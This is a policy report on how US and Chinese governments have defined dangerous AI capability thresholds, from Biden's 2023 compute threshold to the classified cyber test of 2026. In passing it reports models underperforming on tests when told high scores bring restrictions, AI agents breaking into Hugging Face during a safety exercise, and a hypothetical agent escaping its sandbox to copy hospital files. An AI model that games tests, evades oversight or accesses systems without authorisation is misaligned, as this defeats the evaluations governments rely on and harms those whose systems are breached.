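# US and Chinese government positions on defining dangerous AI capability thresholds

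## What is an AI capability threshold, and what counts as a government's position on one?

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), a threshold is a stated line that triggers a duty once an AI system or an event crosses it. A company may have to report, test or hold back a model, or a government may have to notify another state. Strictly, a capability threshold depends on what a model can do, but the phrase is also used loosely for any such threshold, including those based on a model's size or on an accident that has already happened. Since October 2023, the United States and China have both issued many texts that bear on which AI systems are dangerous. These range from rules that legally bind companies to records of a president's informal remarks to reporters.

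### What a threshold does

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the basic form of a threshold as an if-then commitment, in which a developer takes steps fixed in advance if its model turns out to have a stated dangerous ability. Fixing the steps in advance matters because companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out.

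A threshold differs from a ban, which writers on AI often call a red line. For example, a rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch applies to every AI system, however capable, so nobody has to test a model to know whether the rule covers it.

Governments took up the idea of thresholds at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement there, promising to identify the points at which the risk from an advanced model would be severe without safeguards. The signatories left setting those thresholds to later work.

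### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Suppose a government sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as the United States did in 2023, and a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26. The run would take about 116 days on 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. The company can calculate the total compute before training starts, so the government learns about the model before it exists. Koessler and colleagues value compute thresholds for this reason, but only as a first filter, because compute is a very imperfect guide to risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data and new model designs also improve a model's abilities without extra compute. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which developers need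 about a third as much compute each year for the same result, with a plausible range from a half to a sixth. At that rate, a rival could match the hypothetical model a year later with about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and would not have to report it.

Testing a model measures its dangerous abilities more directly than counting the compute used to train it. Suppose a government keeps twenty practice computer networks, modeled on those of real companies, and sets its threshold at breaking into ten without human help. If a new model breaks into thirteen, its developer must inform the government and keep the model off the market until it has added safeguards, however little compute the training took. Koessler and colleagues would make capability thresholds of this sort the main trigger for safety measures, although they add that harm also depends on how many people want to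 misuse a model and how well society defends itself. Test results can also be misleading. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. Such a model might break into only nine networks during the test and fall below the threshold, even though it could break into thirteen.

A third method grades risk. Older industries do this with numbers. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks that reliably, so governments tend to sort AI systems by type and use instead. China's version is risk grading, also translated as tiered and category-based management. Suppose a ministry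 has four levels. A language model that answers hotel guests is in level one and needs no approval. A water company then puts the same model in charge of its pumps, and that system is in level three, where the operator must pass a security assessment and keep an engineer on duty. Because the model is the same, neither a compute count nor a capability test would distinguish the two systems. The drawback is that officials must judge each use, and two ministries may judge differently.

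An incident trigger applies only after something has happened. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, leaves its test environment at a company in California and copies patient files from a hospital in Chongqing. Even though the model was below every compute threshold and passed every test, the company must report the break-in to the US government within a day, and the US government must notify the Chinese government.

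VOA reports that a similar break-in happened in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorized access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger for the two states to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The hypothetical theft of files would clearly meet Triolo's criterion but might not meet Chan's. Any incident trigger works only after the event, and Triolo noted that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents.

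### Two dangers that resist a simple line

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of developing AI, such as writing training code and running experiments. It becomes recursive self-improvement when each generation of systems helps build a stronger one. Governments have reason to worry about the speed of this process, since Bengio and colleagues write that decades of progress could happen in years if every advance also hastened the next. How likely this is remains disputed. In a pilot study they cite, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Annual tests by regulators would be of little use in such a period. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft all cover some form of AI research automation in their safety policies, but these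 are company policies, not US government positions.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions: the system has the ability to undermine control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Some experts think such a case could end in human extinction, while others find the scenario implausible.

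Definitions of "loss of control" also vary between texts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes people passively ceding control as well as AI systems trying to take it. The European Union's code of practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible causes, so the two dangers overlap. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that there is no common definition clear enough to act on.

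A government that says AI should stay "under human control" may mean that agents should not resist shutdown, or that armies should not let software choose targets. An incident trigger avoids part of this ambiguity, because two states can agree that an agent broke into a server even if they disagree about whether anyone had lost control of it.

### How much weight a text carries

The ranking below orders official texts by how firmly and how fully they fix one government's position.

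| Rank | Kind of text | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law and regulation | Binds companies; regulators or courts can enforce it | China's Interim Measures for generative AI services |
| 2 | Executive order | Binds US federal agencies, and companies where an existing law allows; a later president can revoke it | The US order of October 2023 |
| 3 | Technical standard or guidance | Describes good practice; usually voluntary | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework |
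| 4 | Diplomatic proposal | Shows what one government wants others to accept | China's Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 5 | Joint statement | Holds wording that several governments accepted; rarely enforceable | The Bletchley Declaration |
| 6 | Readout | One government's own published summary of a meeting | The White House fact sheet of September 2026 |
| 7 | Leader's remark | Shows intent or mood; the speaker can change it the next day | Trump's answers to reporters |

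A diplomatic proposal ranks fourth, ahead of a joint statement in fifth, even though it binds nobody, because a government drafts it alone and can include everything it wants. A joint statement is limited to what the other side would also sign. It counts for more on the narrower question of what Washington and Beijing both accept.

Chinese guidance on AI is easy to mistake for law. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, names recursive self-improvement in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, but the framework is guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. The binding duties are in the Interim Measures and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some Chinese standards are also mandatory, and those belong in the first rank.

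Readouts need a different caution, because each side writes its own. The White House promised a relationship of "strategic stability" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May 2026 Beijing summit, and China did the same in its account. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two accounts and concludes that the governments meant different things by the phrase. The two sides can also use different terms. After the September summit, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Two months later, Xi was still talking about artificial intelligence in the Xinhua account carried by Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). "Super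 intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so its use in a US text does not indicate a capability threshold.

Remarks rank last as evidence of a government's position because speakers do not draft them. In his speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026, Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation of SI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Within days he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), *Bessent*. The two remarks need not conflict, since a deal between two states is not global regulation, but neither specifies what a company must report. In a single interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and then spoke only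 of a "major military operation", a difference that someone drafting a joint text would have had to resolve.

### Who speaks for each state

In the United States, the White House issues executive orders and the fact sheets that serve as readouts. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The Treasury leads the 2026 talks with China, which is unusual for a technical safety issue. Bessent presented the planned dialogue on television during the May summit, To Vima reported, and in September he called the preparatory talks "very successful". State governments do not set the federal position. California law requires developers to report loss of control as a critical safety incident, but this is not evidence of what the federal government would accept from Beijing.

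China's Foreign Ministry publishes summit readouts and answers foreign reporters' questions. Its replies can be narrower than they seem. On 14 September 2026, Reuters asked about American calls to slow the development of the most advanced models, and the spokesman answered that threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao, in The Indian Express, reads this as a response to the framing, not a position on any particular mechanism. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services in China and issues binding rules, often with other ministries. TC260 supplies the technical detail in standards and practice guides. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes the official version of Xi's remarks.

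Scholars at state universities and think tanks are not on this list, even if they have good access to officials. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, which discusses the May agreement, comes from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at one of China's leading public universities. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Such writing helps to show which ideas Chinese experts can discuss in public. Officials may later borrow from it or ignore it, and no ministry is bound by it. A single article can contain both official and personal views. In the Global Times report on the November meeting, Xi's words come from Xinhua and are official, while the interpretation of US politics is a Fudan dean's own.

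American think tanks and international expert reports deserve the same treatment. China was among the countries that nominated advisers for the report by Bengio and colleagues, but according to the report's disclaimer, the findings do not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

### The main texts, October 2023 to November 2026

- 18 October 2023: Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal.
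- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which contains a compute threshold.
- 1 November 2023: The United States and China both join the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.
- 22 May 2024: The United States, but not China, joins the Seoul Ministerial Statement on risk thresholds.
- 9 September 2024: TC260 publishes the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.
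- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes *America's AI Action Plan*.
- 26 July 2025: China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- 15 September 2025: TC260 publishes version 2.0 of its framework.
- 1 November 2025: Xi promotes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at APEC, as reported in Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.
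- 13–15 May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to launch a government dialogue on AI.
- By September 2026: TC260 publishes version 3.0 of its framework.
- 24–26 September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington; both governments announce a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; in Xinhua's account, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control.
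- 20 November 2026: Bessent describes an agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

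## How did the United States define a dangerous AI model from 2023, and why was the threshold rescinded?

The US compute threshold dates from 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*. Section 3(k) of the order describes a dangerous kind of model in words. Section 4.2 sets numerical thresholds for reporting, which do not cover quite the same models.

### The definition in words

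The order used the term "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" is an export-law term for goods with both civilian and military uses. To fit the definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. It had to be trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision, which means predicting hidden parts of the data without human labels. It had to be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

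The order gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

- It makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
- It enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.
- It permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

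The list of examples begins with "such as", so other serious risks could also count. Each example is narrower than its usual label. The weapons example concerns help for non-experts, so a model that only speeds up a trained virologist's work would not clearly fit it. The example on human control requires deception or obfuscation, so it would not cover an AI agent that openly copied itself to servers nobody could shut down, even though people would have lost control of it. That case would have to qualify under the general phrase about serious risk.

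Safeguards did not affect whether a model met the definition. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about nerve agents was still a dual-use foundation model if it could answer them once somebody removed the refusals. This is a sensible rule for a government that worries about theft, because a thief who copies a model can also remove its safety training.

The definition included no score, list of tasks or method for deciding when performance was "high". The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. But reporting was to start within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, so Commerce had to decide which companies must report before anyone had agreed on how to measure the dangers.

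### The numbers that stood in for the definition

Biden's order set interim thresholds, to apply until Commerce set its own. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that was in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

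The order used its threshold of 10^26 operations to identify models that might be dangerous, not to define danger. It required reports from companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, and the companies' test results were supposed to show whether those models were dangerous. The threshold could capture a harmless model and miss one that met every part of the written definition.

The section only required companies to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its parameters), how they protected both from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until NIST published its guidelines, companies had to share the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Whatever the results showed, the section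 did not require companies to delay a model or ask permission before releasing it.

The order tied compute more closely to danger for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It told Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who rents their machines to train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce defined which models had such capabilities, the order treated a model as having them if it required more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster of the size described above. A Chinese developer renting computers in Virginia could have come under the rule because of the size of its training run, without any evidence about what the model could do.

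### What 10^26 operations means in practice

A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would reach the main threshold of 10^26 operations in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters never run at their theoretical maximum, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% of that maximum, the same run takes about 28.9 days.

| Kind of model | Interim threshold | Time at full use | Time at 40% use |
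|---|---|---|---|
| Any model | 10^26 operations | 11.6 days | 28.9 days |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 operations | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |

The cluster threshold thus matches the model threshold, because a reportable cluster could produce a reportable model in about a month. Such a cluster would need 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. The company in the earlier example, with 20,000 of these chips, would have had to report its model of 2 × 10^26 operations but not its cluster. A company that split its chips between two data centers, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would not have had to report either site.

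Developers usually estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of data, often a word or part of one. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter, for a total of about six.

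Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, ten percent below the threshold. With 16.7 trillion tokens, the model would cross it. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take only 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

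In practice, the compute threshold applied to much larger models than the written definition did. A model with 20 billion parameters was large enough for the definition, which required "tens of billions". But under the formula, it would have had to train on about 833 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, about 55 times as many as the trillion-parameter model in the example.

The biological threshold, by contrast, covered models that fell outside the definition. A DNA model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. It does not meet the definition, because it is too small, was not trained on broad data and is not useful in a wide range of contexts. But the interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold. The drafters evidently thought that a narrow biological model could be dangerous at a thousandth of the compute set for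 general models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute measures danger in general.

### The reporting rule of September 2024

Commerce first collected this information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September 2024 it proposed making the reporting requirement permanent. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) proposed quarterly reports covering the past three months and any activity planned for the next six. A company whose models and clusters no longer met the conditions would have had to file seven more reports confirming that nothing had changed before it could stop reporting.

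According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. It raised the minimum network speed for covered clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The summary gives no separate threshold for biological models.

The legal basis for the quarterly reports was the Defense Production Act, which allows a president to collect information from industry for national defense. This shaped the reasons Commerce gave for them, which covered both safety and industrial policy. The government wanted to know what harmful abilities developers had found and how well they protected models from hostile actors. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which made the proposal, wrote in its press release about limiting the risk of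 misuse by foreign adversaries and non-state actors. In the Federal Register notice, Commerce also argued that American arms makers would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive, and that the reports would help the government decide whether to stimulate the models' development.

The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office four months later, so the survey was the main time the government compelled developers to report.

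### The test list of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Instead of counting compute, it listed abilities to test. It told the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most advanced models of the day) before their release. The institute was to examine whether a model could:

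- aid offensive cyber operations;
- accelerate the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models "with such capabilities".

The institute could add other risks. The Energy Department took charge of nuclear and radiological testing, and the National Security Agency was to build up classified tests for cyber attacks.

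The last item on the list is the closest either Biden text comes to mentioning AI research automation, which is absent from the 2023 definition. "Such capabilities" refers to the dangers named before it, so the item covers only AI that could multiply those dangers. A model that trained a system to write attack code would fall under it, but one that trained a translation system without human help would not, even though that is also AI research automation. The item therefore doesn't address whether AI could speed up AI development as a whole, which is the question behind recursive self-improvement. One could argue that a model able to build a dangerous system can probably build a harmless one too, so the same test would give evidence on both. Even so, the text does not support the claim that the US government set a threshold for self-improving AI.

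The memorandum also set no threshold for the other dangers. Testing required the developer's consent, and there was no pass mark. If officials concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would send the finding and any recommendations to the developer, who could decide what to do. NSM-25 is good evidence of which abilities worried the government in late 2024, but it does not specify how much of each ability was too much.

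Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates to 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSM-25 had outlasted the executive order by more than sixteen months, although its deadline for the first tests, 22 April 2025, fell after the change of president. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called NSM-25 outdated and accused it of burdening the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates" and leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

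NSPM-11 has no comparable list of dangerous abilities. The testing it requires is meant to check whether the AI systems that soldiers and intelligence officers use are reliable and secure. It also requires those systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This requirement applies only to systems the government itself will use, so a developer with no national security customers has no duty under it.

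### Model weights and the AI Diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week in office, the Commerce Department gave the 10^26 threshold a stronger legal effect by issuing the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It was an interim final rule, which an agency adopts without first publishing a proposal for comment. It was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Most of the attention went to the rule's worldwide licence requirement for chips, but Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that it also contained the first US export controls on AI model weights.

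Weights are an obvious thing to control because anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. The US control on weights applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, it covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, and excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download.

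Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the models perform equally well on every test of weapons knowledge and hacking. The control applies if one company sends its private weights to a data center abroad, but not if the other publishes its weights online, where users in every country can copy them. The rule thus protected an American lead in models that others could not yet obtain. It would make little sense as a definition of dangerous models, because publishing a dangerous model increases the danger.

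The change in duty mattered as much as the change in subject. The 2023 order required companies that crossed the 10^26 threshold to send information to the federal government, while the Diffusion rule would have required them to get its permission.

### The revocation and the reasons officials gave

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists the AI order 59th among 78 revoked orders and other actions. Its opening statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI.

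Trump gave his reasons three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), where he described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and set the goal of "global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that goal. He also requested the action plan that appeared in July 2025. The White House's fact sheet for the new order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), called Biden's order "dangerous". It criticized "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", requirements that it said would stifle companies and threaten American technological leadership, and "engineered social agendas" in AI systems. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, according to Route Fifty's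 *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025).

The threshold disappeared because it was part of an order that the new president rejected as a whole. These statements contain no mention of 10^26, no argument that compute is a poor measure of danger, and no denial that AI could evade human control or help people build weapons or break into computers. The complaint about burdens could apply to the reporting duty, but it could equally apply to the order's many instructions on civil rights, labor and consumer protection. The revocation is therefore only weak evidence about the Trump administration's view of compute thresholds, though it is strong evidence that the administration opposed Biden's way of regulating AI.

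Biden relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity when he told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report large foreign training runs. That instruction is no longer in force, but in a letter to Congress of 17 March 2025, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump reported that the emergency remained in effect. A president who wanted to issue the instruction again would not have to declare a new emergency.

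The Diffusion rule lasted four months. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers to ignore it in the meantime. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), Commerce claimed that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and imposed burdensome new requirements on companies. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security added that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share the technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

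These objections concern chips and allies. The complaint about second-tier countries has no bearing on whether 10^26 is the right threshold for controlling model weights, and the officials quoted did not discuss the weight control separately. On the same day, Commerce issued new guidance on the use of Huawei's Ascend chips. Nextgov describes this guidance as part of a set of measures on AI chips overseas. The administration was willing to restrict AI hardware for national security, but by then it had abandoned both federal rules that imposed a duty based on a model's size.

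### Does a compute number go stale?

The officials did not make the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, that efficiency gains make a fixed number outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute needed falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would have needed about 2.6 × 10^25 when Trump revoked the order, and about 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026. Their range is wide, and the uncertainty grows over three years. The 2026 figure is 1.25 × 10^25 if requirements only halve each year, and 4.6 × 10^23 if they fall to a sixth.

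Even at the middle figure, a developer could have stayed below both 2023 thresholds. A company with 2,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% use, could reach 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in about 54 days. Its model would be at 4% of the model threshold and its cluster at 2% of the cluster threshold. If the 2023 model could help an amateur make a weapon, so could this one, but the developer would not have to report it to the government. Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it calculate for longer before it responds, and that calculation does not count toward the 10^26 threshold.

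Defenders of the threshold can reply that it would become outdated only if nobody updated it. The order's drafters expected it to need revision and told Commerce to update it "as needed on a regular basis". In its 2024 proposal, Commerce also expected to revise its conditions as technology advanced. But that proposal, issued less than eleven months after the order, used the same 10^26 figure, although on the middle estimate the equivalent had already fallen to about 3.9 × 10^25.

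The order also leaves open what the threshold is for, which affects how it should be updated. A threshold meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability must fall as efficiency improves, and each cut brings in more developers, including small firms and universities. A threshold meant for monitoring the most advanced models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, must rise as developers spend more on training, or it will cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. The efficiency argument is very damaging to the first kind of threshold but much less so to the second, because developers who discover how to do more with less compute usually go on to use large amounts of it as well. A government that sees the largest models early has some time to prepare before models trained with less compute have the same abilities.

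Koessler and colleagues defend compute only as a first filter. A model may deliberately underperform on a test, as some did in the experiments described earlier, but it cannot reduce the amount of compute used to train it. This advantage matters for the danger that the 2023 definition called evasion of human control, where the model's honesty is in doubt.

Wrongly flagging a harmless model matters more under a licensing threshold than under a reporting threshold. Under a reporting threshold, the developer fills in a form and the government reads unremarkable test results, whereas under a licensing threshold the developer may lose a foreign customer to a competitor. The 2023 order used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold, and the Diffusion rule used the same number for licensing, with no better evidence that it separated dangerous models from safe ones. The charge that the government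 was burdening innovation therefore had more force against the Diffusion rule than against the reporting duty, which was less burdensome and was the only one of the two that gave officials information about dangerous abilities.

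## What has the US government put in place of the rescinded threshold?

The Trump administration had abandoned compute thresholds by May 2025. In their place, it has so far used a classified test of hacking ability, an export-control letter to one company and a one-page accord that companies follow voluntarily.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in it, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Most are instructions to federal agencies. The entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector.

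One recommendation in the AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Bullock (2025) welcomes this passage in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The risks listed in the plan are cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI is to work with developers to evaluate their most advanced models for these risks, while NIST and other agencies recruit more experts. CAISI is also to help the teams that respond to cyberattacks prepare for incidents involving AI.

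The plan sets no threshold, either in compute or in test scores, and a bad result in a CAISI evaluation would not oblige the developer to do anything. Its list of dangers is shorter than Biden's because it omits the evasion of human control. The plan supports research into how models reach their answers, but mainly because the armed forces cannot rely on systems they do not understand.

The plan also directs CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. These evaluations provide no evidence about the dangers discussed here, because a model could fail them and still be useless to a hacker or a weapons maker.

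Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* lists countering adversaries in international bodies among the plan's security aims. The plan names China as the adversary. It criticizes work on AI at the United Nations, the G7 and elsewhere for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and objects to Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce Departments to use American influence in those bodies to argue for rules that favor innovation. The plan mentions China in this context only as a rival, though this does not rule out an agreement with Beijing on a particular danger.

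### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would at first release its new model, Mythos, only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defenses before the technology became widely available. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that models of this kind cause alarm because they can find flaws in crucial software that people have overlooked for years, and an attacker could use the same ability to break in.

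On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that limits the government to 30 days with each new model. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a draft that Politico published on 22 May would have allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Newsday reports that he was worried about weakening America's technological lead.

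This order, number 14409, instructs agencies to create a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects secret government networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

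| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What brings a model under the order | More than 10^26 operations in training | Performance on classified tests of cyber ability |
| Who sets the threshold | The president at first, then the Commerce Department | The NSA director |
| Who knows where it is | Everyone | Officials, and developers they choose to inform |
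| What the developer must do | Report to the Commerce Department | Nothing, but it may offer access for up to 30 days |

The June order therefore introduced a capability threshold in the strict sense, which Biden's order never did, and a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. But crossing it imposes no duty on the developer. The order describes a "voluntary framework", and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or permits for new models.

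A developer also cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. In the earlier example of twenty practice networks, the developer knew that breaking into ten was enough to cross the threshold. Under the June order, the developer would give the model to the government and might learn only that it was over the threshold. If the next version broke into two more networks, the developer would have to ask again.

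The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as power grid operators. Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does, and the order also lets them help choose the partners. Press accounts usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so models that are dangerous in other ways fall outside it. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen but is mediocre at breaking into computers. It would meet Biden's written definition, but it would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still evaluate its biological abilities under the Action Plan if the developer agreed. The June order does not name CAISI and gives its parent body, NIST, only a consulting role.

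The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also describes an apparent shift in federal policy away from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, and toward AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

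The order's section on crime fits that description. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to steal data for an unlawful purpose. The section is written for human offenders, so it would be hard to apply to an agent that broke into a hospital's network without anyone telling it to.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

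On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order ruling out licenses under its framework, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or making them available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used an "is-informed" letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter lets officials require one company to get a license for a particular item without writing a general regulation.

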